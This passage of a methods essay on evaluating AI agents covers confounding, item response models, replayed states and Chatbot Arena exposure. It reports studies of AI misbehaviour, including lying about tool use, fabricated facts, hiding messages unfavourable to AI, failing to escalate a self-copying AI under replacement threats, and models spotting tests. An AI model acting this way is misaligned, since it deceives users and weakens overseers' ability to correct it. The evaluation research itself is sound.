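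It would not remove every difference between the users. They chose their own models, and people who wanted risky content may have preferred Vicuna. Jin and Syrgkanis address this kind of confounding with a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. They use the experiment to learn how users score outputs of different kinds, and then run every model on the same saved requests:

value of a model on a request = the average expected score of the outputs that the model produces for it

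Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under their assumptions, the experiment and the reruns are enough to identify this value. The logs can make the estimate more precise, but it is valid without them. In a test on news summaries, they measured how much quality users would lose by following the estimates instead of always getting the best model. With 2,000 logged results and only 20 randomised ones, the loss was 0.0170 without the logs and 0.0128 with the best method that used them. With 200 randomised results, the logs no longer helped, and the losses were 0.0121 and 0.0128 respectively.

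The proof covers only single replies that depend on nothing but the saved input. An agent running a shop changes its own later inputs with every order it places, so an evaluator can't simply feed another agent the same sequence.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

So far the evaluator has known which events were easy and which were hard. Often nobody knows in advance, and labelling an event hard because agents failed at it would be circular if done carelessly. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the difficulty of events and the ability of systems together. The simplest, the Rasch model, is the standard capability formula with the steepness fixed at 1:

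P(success) = σ(θ − b)

A program searches for the abilities (θ) and difficulties (b) that make the recorded results most likely. It does not need results for events that a system did not meet. Failing at an event where most systems succeed lowers a system's estimated ability more than failing at one where most systems fail.

For the two shop agents, the model places hard failures about 3.2 units above easy ones in difficulty and B about 0.55 units above A in ability, so B's odds of success at any given event are about 1.7 times A's. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that ability in such a model is defined by the model and is not an observed success rate. Readers can't tell from a lead of 0.55 units how much more often B would succeed in the shop, so the evaluator should also convert the lead into predicted success rates on a stated mix of events.

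Item response models add little to a ranking when every system has met every event. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of software security, every agent attempted all 250 tasks four times, and ranking the agents by fitted ability gave the same order as ranking them by success rate. Item response models matter more when results are missing. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products facing six kinds of attack, with results missing for a third of the product-attack combinations. Some weak products faced only easy attacks, and some strong ones faced mostly hard attacks. Ranking the products by their average scores gave a correlation of 0.81 with the true order and put the third-best product first. An item response model recovered the true order perfectly.

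That is close to a best case, because Kang generated the results from the same formula that the model then fitted and gave each product 500 tries at every attack it faced. Real systems don't follow the formula exactly, and an open-ended trial may supply only one or two tries. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) relays a warning that difficulty estimates are poor with 30 test-takers, and many AI trials include fewer systems than that.

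### Why the systems need events in common

Suppose A had met only easy failures, recovering from 90% of them, and B only hard ones, recovering from 40%. The two agents might be equally able, with hard failures 2.6 units harder than easy ones, or B might be one unit more able, with hard failures 3.6 units harder. Both explanations predict the same results, so collecting more of the same data would not show which is right. Comparing the agents requires some events that both have met, or a chain of other systems that links them through shared events. A third agent that had met both kinds of failure would show how much harder the hard ones were, provided the difference was the same for all three.

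Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used such chains to put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. Adding the same number to every C and D changes none of the predictions, so they fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero. They also dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, in order to secure enough overlap. On the resulting scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, although benchmarks that challenge the newer model tell little about the older one.

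The scale assumes that a single number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while the reverse held for Gemini models. A model tested mainly on what it does best would get too high a score, as would a shop agent whose chance events suited its strengths. The data also come from scheduled benchmarks, with different models skipping different ones. Chance events are harder to link because the evaluator must first decide whether two incidents in different runs count as the same event.

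Links can also come from components that systems share. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, wanted to combine several leaderboards for coding agents, but few agents appeared on more than one. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. The same language models and scaffolds did recur across leaderboards, in different combinations, so Ge and colleagues gave each its own ability and added the two:

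P(success) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

This assumes that a scaffold gives every model the same boost. It also doesn't work for an agent whose language model or scaffold appears nowhere else in the data.

Ability estimates are less useful when systems have few events in common. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) took results from the test collection BIG-bench and removed scores to match the gaps in developers' real reports. The correlation between estimated ability and scores on tests not used in the estimate dropped from 0.23 to 0.08. Shuffling which scores were missing gave much the same result, so the amount of missing data may have caused most of the drop.

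Schools compare students who take different exams by giving them some of the same questions. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) used a shared set of earlier questions to place students who took different final exams on a common scale. AI evaluators could do the same by inserting a few identical supplier failures into every agent's run and leaving the rest to chance. These shared failures would help evaluators compare how agents handled different chance events, but only if those events required the same skills as the failures.

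### When ability decides which events a system meets

Item response models can handle some forms of unequal exposure. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn (2024), in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, distinguish two cases. In an adaptive exam, a computer gives harder questions to students who have answered well so far. The missing answers cause no bias if the analysis includes all the answers used to select the questions, because the selection depended on nothing else. In other exams, schools assign questions using outside information related to ability, such as the student's level of education. Ignoring this information biases the estimates of difficulty, so analysts usually model the groups of students separately while keeping some questions in common.

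A simulation that makes supplier problems harder after each recorded recovery resembles the adaptive exam. If a company gives its most trusted agent the hardest customers, the evaluator needs to know that and include it in the model.

Trouble that an agent can choose to avoid is harder to adjust for. Suppose agents C and D each recover from 90% of easy failures and would recover from half of the hard ones if they met them all. C can tell which hard failures it could recover from, and it avoids suppliers where it would meet any of the rest. D deals with any supplier. C then recovers from 100% of the hard failures it meets and D from 50%, so an item response model will give C a higher ability estimate, although the two would do equally well on the same events. Avoiding trouble may deserve separate credit, but the model would count it as skill at recovery.

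Exams that let students choose their questions raise the same problem. Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, found that, except in extraordinary circumstances, the standard methods are valid only if a student's choices carry no information, beyond what is in the recorded answers, about the student's ability or how the student would have answered the skipped questions. Agent C breaks this condition, as do students who know their own strengths. Liu and Wang, in *Non-ignorable missingness item response theory models for choice effects in examinee-selected items*, propose modelling the choices along with the answers. This requires further assumptions about how people choose, which can't be fully tested without answers to the skipped questions. An evaluator of AI agents can often obtain those answers by making C face the failures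 it avoided.

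## The view that the event should be staged and tested again

Making agent C face the failures it avoided turns a chance event into a scheduled item. Some evaluators think any chance event worth drawing conclusions from should be staged in this way. In their view, an event that happened once only suggests a hypothesis, such as that a certain model will invent information to get past a form. To measure how often the model does this, evaluators need a test in which they decide when the situation arises, for which systems and how many times.

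The original event can't show how common the behavior is, because it drew attention for its outcome. The report on the iPhone app trial mentions the phone number because the agent invented it. To learn how often agents invent such details, the testers would have to give the same agent the same form 100 times, and do the same with its rivals.

### Restoring the state before the event

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, went back to earlier moments in the runs of coding agents that had failed to fix a software fault. Their method has five steps:

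1. Start a fresh copy of the computing environment and run the agent's recorded commands again in order.
2. After each command, compare the output and the changed files with the record, and drop the run if they don't match.
3. Save the state at the chosen moment and give the agent the recorded history up to that point.
4. Let the agent continue with the steps it had left and a new random seed.
5. Repeat this many times and calculate the share of continuations that succeed.

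That share estimates the value of a moment, V, which is the agent's probability of success if it continues from there. The effect of an event is then

drop = V(just before the event) − V(just after it)

Shen and colleagues used the drop in the agent's chance of success to check language-model judges, which had read the logs and named the step where each run went wrong. At 107 of the 162 steps the judges named, or 66%, the chance of success didn't fall. An evaluator who picks the decisive event by reading a log will often pick the wrong one. The measurement takes a lot of computation, though, with an average of 331 continuations per failed run. Of 94 runs the team tried to reconstruct, 24 didn't replay exactly.

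To compare systems, the evaluator gives each one the same saved state. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) searched 4,568 task attempts by ten models for errors that the models had made on their own, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. They saved the state just after 129 of these errors and had 12 models continue from these states, in a total of 5,760 runs. On the 38 errors from telecom and banking customer service, GPT-6.1-sol completed 8 recoveries without help, and the other 11 models completed none.

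Each model also ran with three levels of help: a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, and guidance on repairing it. Across all models, the share of errors corrected was 2% without help. It stayed at 2% with the notice or the location and rose to 11% with the guidance. Most models therefore had trouble with more than noticing the error, and researchers could not have learned this from an ordinary log.

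Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues looked for a way to fix each error. They demonstrated a fix for 57 errors, proved that no available action could repair 15, and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. Someone scoring chance events from a log might count those 15 as missed opportunities.

In the main study, each model ran only once from each state at each level of help. This compares the models across many situations but gives little evidence of how often a model would recover from any one of them. Restoring the agent's computer also doesn't restore the world outside it. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which starts many branches from one saved state, warns that outside services can make the branches unfold differently.

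### Inserting events at random times

An evaluator can instead leave each agent in its own open-ended run and add the event. In the simulated shop, the evaluator picks a few days of the year at random before the run starts. The agent trades as usual, and on each chosen day a program cancels the agent's next delivery, whichever wholesaler it comes from. The evaluator records whether the agent restocks within a set time, repeats the run with new days and averages the results. The average estimates the probability that the agent recovers from a failed delivery at a random moment in its own run.

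The random timing matters because agents change over a run. Suppose an agent holds large stocks in the first half of the year and recovers from 90% of failures, then holds small stocks in the second half and recovers from 30%. It scores 90% if the failure always comes on the tenth morning, but 60% if failures are spread evenly at random over the year.

This design also provides the overlap that statistical adjustment often lacks, because the evaluator can delay shipments to a CoffeeBench roaster that uses only the reliable farm as often as shipments to any other roaster. Some agents will go bankrupt before the day drawn for them. The evaluator should report those cases instead of drawing another day, since replacing them would leave out the agents that managed worst. The evaluator must also insert only a few delays, or agents will start to plan for them and the trial will no longer resemble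 ordinary trading.

*RippleCP* (2026), which measures when saving its work helps a coding agent, combines insertion with restored states. Two copies of a run start from the same state, and only one saves its work. A program then shuts both down at the same later point, and the evaluator compares how well they recover. The design calls for sampling that later point, but the pilot used one fixed failure for each moment tested. In the shop, an evaluator could copy a run on the drawn day, cancel the delivery in only one copy, and see how much money the failure cost.

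### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has applied the idea to ordinary use of ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure that forecasts how often a new model will misbehave:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
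3. Run an automated audit of the replies to find new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count the known kinds with a fixed grader, itself a language model, and take the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and report how far off the forecast was.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the real rates. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

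| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast anticipated a threefold rise in lying about tools, but its estimate for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

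For prohibited content, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the replays with the company's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by at least half between one model and the next, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the usual test in 7. For the rates themselves, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were about ten times larger.

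On the average score that the team had chosen in advance, the replays did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half. The method is therefore more useful for spotting changes than for refining estimates of rates that have changed little.

Scoring events that happen to occur also works poorly for rare behaviour. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends targeted tests for such risks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) proposes reaching rare behaviour through a series of increasingly severe and less common steps, but its artificial prompts don't reveal how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

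Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions change what it sees next. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without those aids and 50% expected from guessing.

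### How much the situation changes the result

A single staged scene can also mislead, because a model's behaviour may depend on its details. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Propensity Inference* at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, and ran 23 models 628,653 times.

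They varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they affected what a model might gain from misbehaving:

- whether the model had a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted
- whether the model faced replacement or restriction
- whether someone would review its actions
- whether the misbehaviour would work
- whether the instructions described its reasoning as private

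The other six were instructions to avoid misbehaviour, instructions to act independently or consult people, instructions on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label for the model's reasoning.

The models misbehaved in 132,669 runs, or 21%, but the rate varied widely with the workplace. The table combines variants of the same scene.

| What the model did | All 23 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
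|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended deploying an AI despite cheating in its test transcripts | 26,745 of 52,306 (51%) | 639 of 1,014 (63%) | 9 of 1,971 (0.5%) |
| Left a wrong automated decision out of a security review | 33,558 of 70,377 (48%) | 379 of 2,222 (17%) | 783 of 2,608 (30%) |
| Misbehaved over an alert as an email assistant | 28,306 of 86,496 (33%) | 4,668 of 5,081 (92%) | 3,180 of 3,590 (89%) |
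| Leaked company information (two variants) | 25,377 of 145,207 (17%) | 3,706 of 4,413 (84%) | 1 of 2,944 (0.03%) |
| Failed to send an email about buying computer chips | 5,495 of 54,495 (10%) | 382 of 1,775 (22%) | 1,522 of 2,569 (59%) |
| Failed to escalate a report of an AI copying itself elsewhere | 4,638 of 61,907 (7%) | 230 of 2,935 (8%) | 6 of 1,767 (0.3%) |
| Marked an AI security alert as spam | 2,408 of 40,970 (6%) | 249 of 1,745 (14%) | 769 of 2,612 (29%) |
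| Hid a message unfavourable to the AI (three variants) | 6,142 of 116,895 (5%) | 771 of 3,591 (21%) | 369 of 11,489 (3%) |

A chance event in one situation is weak evidence about how two models compare in others. An evaluator who had seen only the chip-buying scene would have thought Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved far worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one who had seen only the scene with cheating in the transcripts would have thought the opposite.

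Even totals from staged tests can mislead. GPT-5 misbehaved in 9% of its runs and GPT-5.2 in 4%, but the researchers ran the models different numbers of times in each workplace. If all 11 workplaces count equally, the rates are 2.7% and 2.5%. All of GPT-5's misbehaviour came from the security review, where it left out the wrong decision in 678 of 2,248 runs.

To separate the factors, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a model of the odds of misbehaviour, the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

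odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b is the starting level for a model in a workplace, and each c is the effect of one factor's setting. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict over that goal, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. The strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the behaviour.

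Some of these effects depend heavily on one workplace, where the Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the chip-buying email unless there was a goal conflict. When the team left out the four most ambiguous workplaces, including this one, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

The 21% also isn't an estimate of how often models misbehave in ordinary work. The first versions of the tests typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. Some of the misbehaviour was also unintentional. In the scene with the transcripts, many models recommended deployment because they hadn't read everything.

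### Why striking events look weaker on retest

Suppose 20 identical agents each have a 50% chance of recovering from any supplier failure, and each faces ten failures. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will recover from about eight on average. If the evaluator gives that agent ten more failures, it will recover from about five, because it is unlikely to be as lucky again.

When agents really do differ, the result usually falls only part of the way. With the assumptions used earlier for pooling, an average of 50% and κ equal to 10, an agent that recovered from eight out of ten should expect

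(8 + 10 × 0.5)/(10 + 10) = 65%

on a retest. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It applies to alarming events as well as impressive ones, because in both cases people choose what to retest by how extreme it looked.

Shen and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for the largest drop in each failed run's chance of success. They first estimated that chance from eight continuations at each point, then used at least 32 around the largest drop. In 34 of the 47 runs, the estimated drop then shrank so much that another drop, which they hadn't rechecked in the same way, became the largest.

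Järviniemi and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which an evaluator threatens a model with replacement, sees no misbehaviour, and keeps rewriting the scene until some appears. When the evaluator then removes the threat, the misbehaviour becomes less common. But almost any change would have lowered the rate, because the evaluator had tuned the scene with the threat in it, so the drop doesn't show that the model was protecting itself. To limit this effect, the team tested its revisions on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. A simpler safeguard is to keep the runs that suggested a hypothesis out of the data that test it.

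A weak result on a retest can also mean that the evaluator rebuilt the situation badly. Running the original system in the rebuilt situation helps show whether this happened. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own deployment. Any difference between the new replies and the original ones, beyond sampling noise, had to come from the simulation, which caused most of the largest forecasting errors.

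### Objections and replies

Evaluators can only stage events that somebody has thought of. This is a serious limitation if staging replaces open-ended trials, but chance events can suggest what to stage, and they are useful as early warnings even without a retest. Replaying ordinary conversations also requires less foresight than writing scenes. OpenAI's audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before it reached users in GPT-5.1, but the team established this in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

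A restored state is also the product of another system's choices. Most of the models in *SecondChance* had to fix problems that a different model had created, and a careful agent might never have created them. Random insertion avoids this because each agent faces the failure in its own run. For replays, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own, and compared the rates. With a perfect simulation, using the older model's conversations would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. That is reassuring for single chat replies, but an agent that inherits hundreds of another system's decisions could be affected much more. Evaluators should therefore take starting states from several systems and report results separately for each source.

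Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it correctly labelled 99% to 100% of the conversations from several conventional tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, so replaying seems to remove most of the clues that a conversation is a test.

Written scenes give a model more signs that it is being tested. In the *Propensity Inference* runs, Järviniemi and colleagues found no strong evidence on whether suspicion of a test changed behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 91% of the sampled runs with cheating in the transcripts, where it almost never misbehaved, and in only 19% of the chip-buying runs, where it misbehaved most of the time. But in the scene with the alert, it suspected a test 96% of the time and still misbehaved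 in 89% of runs.

### Scheduled stations and real patients

Medical schools have long used both staged and unstaged assessments. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, students rotate through the same set of stations, often with actors as patients. In a mini-clinical evaluation exercise, or mini-CEX, a trainer watches a student deal with whichever patient is on the ward.

Rogausch, Beyeler and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of students' prior clinical skills and context characteristics on mini-CEX*, compared a staged clinical exam with workplace observations for students in Bern. The students took the exam, a nine-station OSCE, and had 11 workplace observations the following year. Reliability measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the parts of an assessment rank the students. It was 0.78 and 0.74 for the two versions of the OSCE and 0.70 for the workplace scores.

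By those figures, the workplace scores were nearly as reliable, but the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.26. Measurement error explains only part of that low correlation, since scores this reliable could correlate at up to about 0.73.

Differences between trainers accounted for over seven times as much of the variation in workplace scores as differences between students. Junior doctors gave marks about half a point higher than heads of department on a ten-point scale. If a different trainer had judged each encounter, variation of that size would imply a reliability nearer 0.4 than 0.70. Similarly, a score in an open-ended AI trial could mostly reflect the situations the agent met and the judge that read its log.

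Scheduled stations aren't automatically reliable either. *Assessment formats in dental medicine* gives a reliability of about 0.56 for OSCEs with fewer than ten stations and 0.74 for those with more, and *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* says OSCEs usually need at least four hours of testing. For the mini-CEX, *Framework for an effective assessment* cites a study that needed about nine encounters, each with a different assessor.

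Rogausch and colleagues excluded from their analysis one student who had done moderately well in the OSCE but received extremely low marks on the wards. The trainers may have seen a real weakness that didn't show up in the nine OSCE stations, or they may have been unusually strict. Staging similar encounters for that student, with new assessors who hadn't seen the marks, would help to show which.

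## Whether the opportunities a system meets are luck or its own doing

Medical students on a ward seldom choose their patients, so it would be unfair to mark one down for meeting a difficult case. An AI agent often has more influence over what it meets. If an agent running a shop keeps almost no cash in reserve, it will face more emergencies than a careful rival, and an evaluator who scores only how it handles them will overlook how often they occur. Evaluators who count totals treat differences in exposure as part of the agent's performance, while those who divide by the number of opportunities treat them as circumstances to correct for.

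Either can be right, because exposure can differ through chance, through other people's choices, or through the system's own conduct.

### Telling luck from conduct

When a CoffeeBench roaster places 40 orders with the less reliable farm, luck typically moves its number of late shipments up or down by about three. Placing those orders with the other farm lowers the number by 13. Most of the gap in late shipments between two roasters that use different farms therefore comes from the choice of farm.

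The roaster's choice of farm is partly luck at first, because nobody tells it which farm is reliable. If delays are independent, a roaster that places its first five orders with the worse farm has an 88% chance of at least one late shipment, compared with 10% at the better farm. After those orders, it has some evidence, and continuing to buy from the worse farm is more clearly its own decision. That decision may be sensible, since the worse farm produces more cheaply.

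Evaluators can separate the three causes by running more trials. Repeated runs of one agent with new random seeds show how much its exposure varies by chance. Evaluators can also give every agent the same starting conditions and assign users or customers to agents at random, which removes the effect of people choosing different agents for different work. If some agents still get into more trouble on average, the cause is how they behave and how others react to them.

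### Unequal exposure in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators decide how often each model appears. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with models on the site's leaderboard.

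They found that some developers' models took part in a much larger share of a day's contests than others did. The highest daily share for any one model was 34% at Google and OpenAI, 22% at xAI and 3.3% at Reka, a smaller start-up.

Unequal sampling does not in itself raise a model's score, because the site does not rank models by their number of wins. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

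and β is a model's strength. This is the Rasch model with the opponent's strength in place of the difficulty of an event. A model that appears in ten times as many contests gets a score about three times as precise, but not a higher one.

More exposure can still help a developer indirectly. A company that serves its own model can train on the prompts that Arena users send to it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as its judge. The experiment shows that such data can be valuable, but not how much any developer gained on the live site.

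Private testing gives a developer a different advantage. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased variants that Meta tested before it launched Llama 4. A developer could publish only the best variant's score. Even if all the variants were equally good, the highest score would tend to be a lucky one.

To check this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the operators. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored in between. Each score had a 95% interval of roughly ±21 points. With errors of that size, the best of ten identical variants would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22.

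Arena correctly pointed out that the two intervals overlap, so the gap was ordinary noise, but a developer who publishes the higher score still benefits from noise. Arena's better argument is that a published model keeps collecting votes, which gradually remove the effect of luck. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

It also objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. Their paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the real gain.

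If a developer's variants really differ, fresh votes do not remove the advantage of testing many of them. A developer that tries 27 is likely to find one that Arena's users like better than a rival's only variant. Arena sees such testing as a service that helps developers find their best models, and says any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for. It also says it deliberately shows the best models more often, to make the site more pleasant to use. A model's exposure on Arena therefore depends on the operators' choices, which depend partly on how good the model is.

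Since September 2025, Arena has tagged models that were tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until they collect enough new votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Readers can use the tag to see which scores may be due to luck, but it does not give developers equal numbers of tries.

### When users trust an agent with more

Users can also determine how much opportunity an agent has to succeed or fail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, a coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of these work periods last less than about 45 seconds. The cut-off for the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

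The figure rose smoothly rather than jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that regular users were also starting to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself was improving. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, so a cautious user's agent has to stop often even if it could safely continue. Newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

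The smooth rise is only suggestive, because users may take weeks to switch to a new model or discover what it can do. Better evidence is that the longest work periods became somewhat shorter after mid-January, although there is no reason to think the models had got worse. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that people were also returning from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

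Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its work periods, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they were still paying attention, letting it run and stepping in when something went wrong. Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". An evaluator who counted errors per session would partly be measuring how much work users had been willing to hand over.

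Dividing by opportunities doesn't remove the user's influence. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with 5 for a novice. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions and 4% of novices' ended in success that could be verified from the record, after adjusting for the kind of work and its value. The agent's recovery rate therefore depends on who is directing it. Some of the gap may come from how expertise was measured, since a language model rated each user's expertise from the same transcript, and a session that goes well can make its user look more expert.

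### Harder work for stronger systems

People also choose which system to use for which job. In medicine, a similar choice causes confounding by indication, in which the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. *The LAI–Oral Antipsychotic Efficacy–Effectiveness Paradox in Schizophrenia* (2026) describes how doctors tend to prescribe long-acting injections to patients who have often missed doses or are likely to relapse. These patients would do worse on any drug, so the injections look less effective than they are. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care* (Sjoding, Luo and colleagues, 2015) uses simulations to study how often the same problem could make a useful treatment for critically ill patients look useless or harmful.

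Users of AI systems sort their work in a similar way. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that people on its website used Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. For every extra $10 an hour that a type of task pays, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on the website and by 2.8 points among customers who connect their own software to the models. If better-paid work is also harder, comparing raw success rates would make Opus look weaker than it is.

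People may also avoid giving an AI system work that they expect it to fail at, which biases its success rate upwards. On a fixed set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. From usage data, Anthropic (2026) estimated that the model reached the same success rate at about 3.5 hours when used through customers' own software and 19 hours when used on the website. Users can break a task into steps and correct the model along the way, which explains part of the difference, but Anthropic also thinks they bring tasks they are fairly confident will work. An evaluator therefore can't assume that ordinary use makes a strong system look worse.

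Random assignment deals with both kinds of sorting. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which sends each user's session to a randomly chosen model and does not reveal which one. Arena defines the effect of a model as

effect of model a = average of Y(a) − average result across all models

where Y(a) is the result a session would have if model a handled it. One week brought 128,244 sessions, enough that models should receive very similar requests on average. There is one complication. If a response looks likely to leave a session broken, Arena may switch to another model partway through. An evaluator should still count that session against the model that received it first, or some of that model's worst sessions will disappear from its record.

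### Emergencies of the agent's own making

Random assignment gives models similar requests, but each model's actions then shape the rest of its session. One of Agent Arena's original scores measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Arena changed this score in September 2026 because a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that was right the first time got no credit. In October it replaced a score for recovering from command-line errors, which had covered only sessions where something went wrong.

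Suppose two agents each run a simulated shop 1,000 times. One agent is cautious and keeps plenty of cash, while the other is bold and spends nearly all its cash on stock. An emergency is a bill that the shop can't pay on time, and a failure is an emergency that closes the shop.

| Per 1,000 runs | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an emergency | 10 | 100 |
| Failures | 5 | 10 |
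| Entry rate | 1% | 10% |
| Share of emergencies handled | 50% | 90% |
| Failures per run | 0.5% | 1% |

The bold agent handles a much larger share of its emergencies and still causes twice as many failures. The arithmetic is

failures per run = entry rate × (1 − share handled)

The system gets into emergencies ten times as often as its rival and fails in one-fifth as large a share of them, so it causes twice as many failures. To cause no more failures than its rival, it would have to handle 95% of its emergencies or get into only half as many.

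The share handled may not even show which agent is better at handling emergencies, because the two agents' emergencies can differ. A shock, such as a sudden repair bill, has to be large to use up the cautious agent's reserve, but a small one is enough for the bold agent. In a causal diagram, where an arrow means that one thing affects another, the situation looks like this:

```
   ┌────────── handling ──────────┐
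   │                              ↓
 agent ─────→ emergency ─────→ failure
                  ↑               ↑
                  └─size of shock─┘
```

Before any selection, the size of the shock is unrelated to which agent runs the shop. Looking only at emergencies makes the two correlated, because a cautious agent in an emergency has probably suffered a large shock. Statisticians call the emergency a collider, because the arrows from the agent and the shock meet there in a causal diagram. Selecting cases by a collider can make two unrelated causes appear related. Assigning agents to shops at random does not prevent this, because the selection happens afterwards.

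Suppose 10 of the 1,000 runs have a large shock that causes an emergency under either agent, and another 90 have a small shock that causes one only under the bold agent. The cautious agent fails in 5 of the 10 large shocks. All three versions of the bold agent below have the same overall record, 10 failures in 100 emergencies:

| Bold agent's failures after 10 large shocks | After 90 small shocks | Compared with the cautious agent on large shocks |
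|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Better |
| 5 | 5 | Equal |
| 9 | 1 | Worse |

If the evaluator recorded the size of each shock, weighting or matching could help with the large ones. For small shocks there is no overlap, because the cautious agent never got into an emergency after one.

Other measures have the same weakness. In Emergence World, the crime rate among survivors depends on which agents the others left alive. In Open-Endedness Bench, an agent that writes down few ideas has few chances to revise them.

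### Comparing only the emergencies both would have met

Principal stratification avoids this mistake by grouping runs according to what would have happened under each agent. In some runs, both agents would have got into an emergency. In others, only one would have, or neither. Let E(a) be 1 if agent a would have got into an emergency in a given run, and let F(a) be 1 if it would have failed. The estimand is

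difference = average of F(bold) − F(cautious), over runs where E(bold) = E(cautious) = 1

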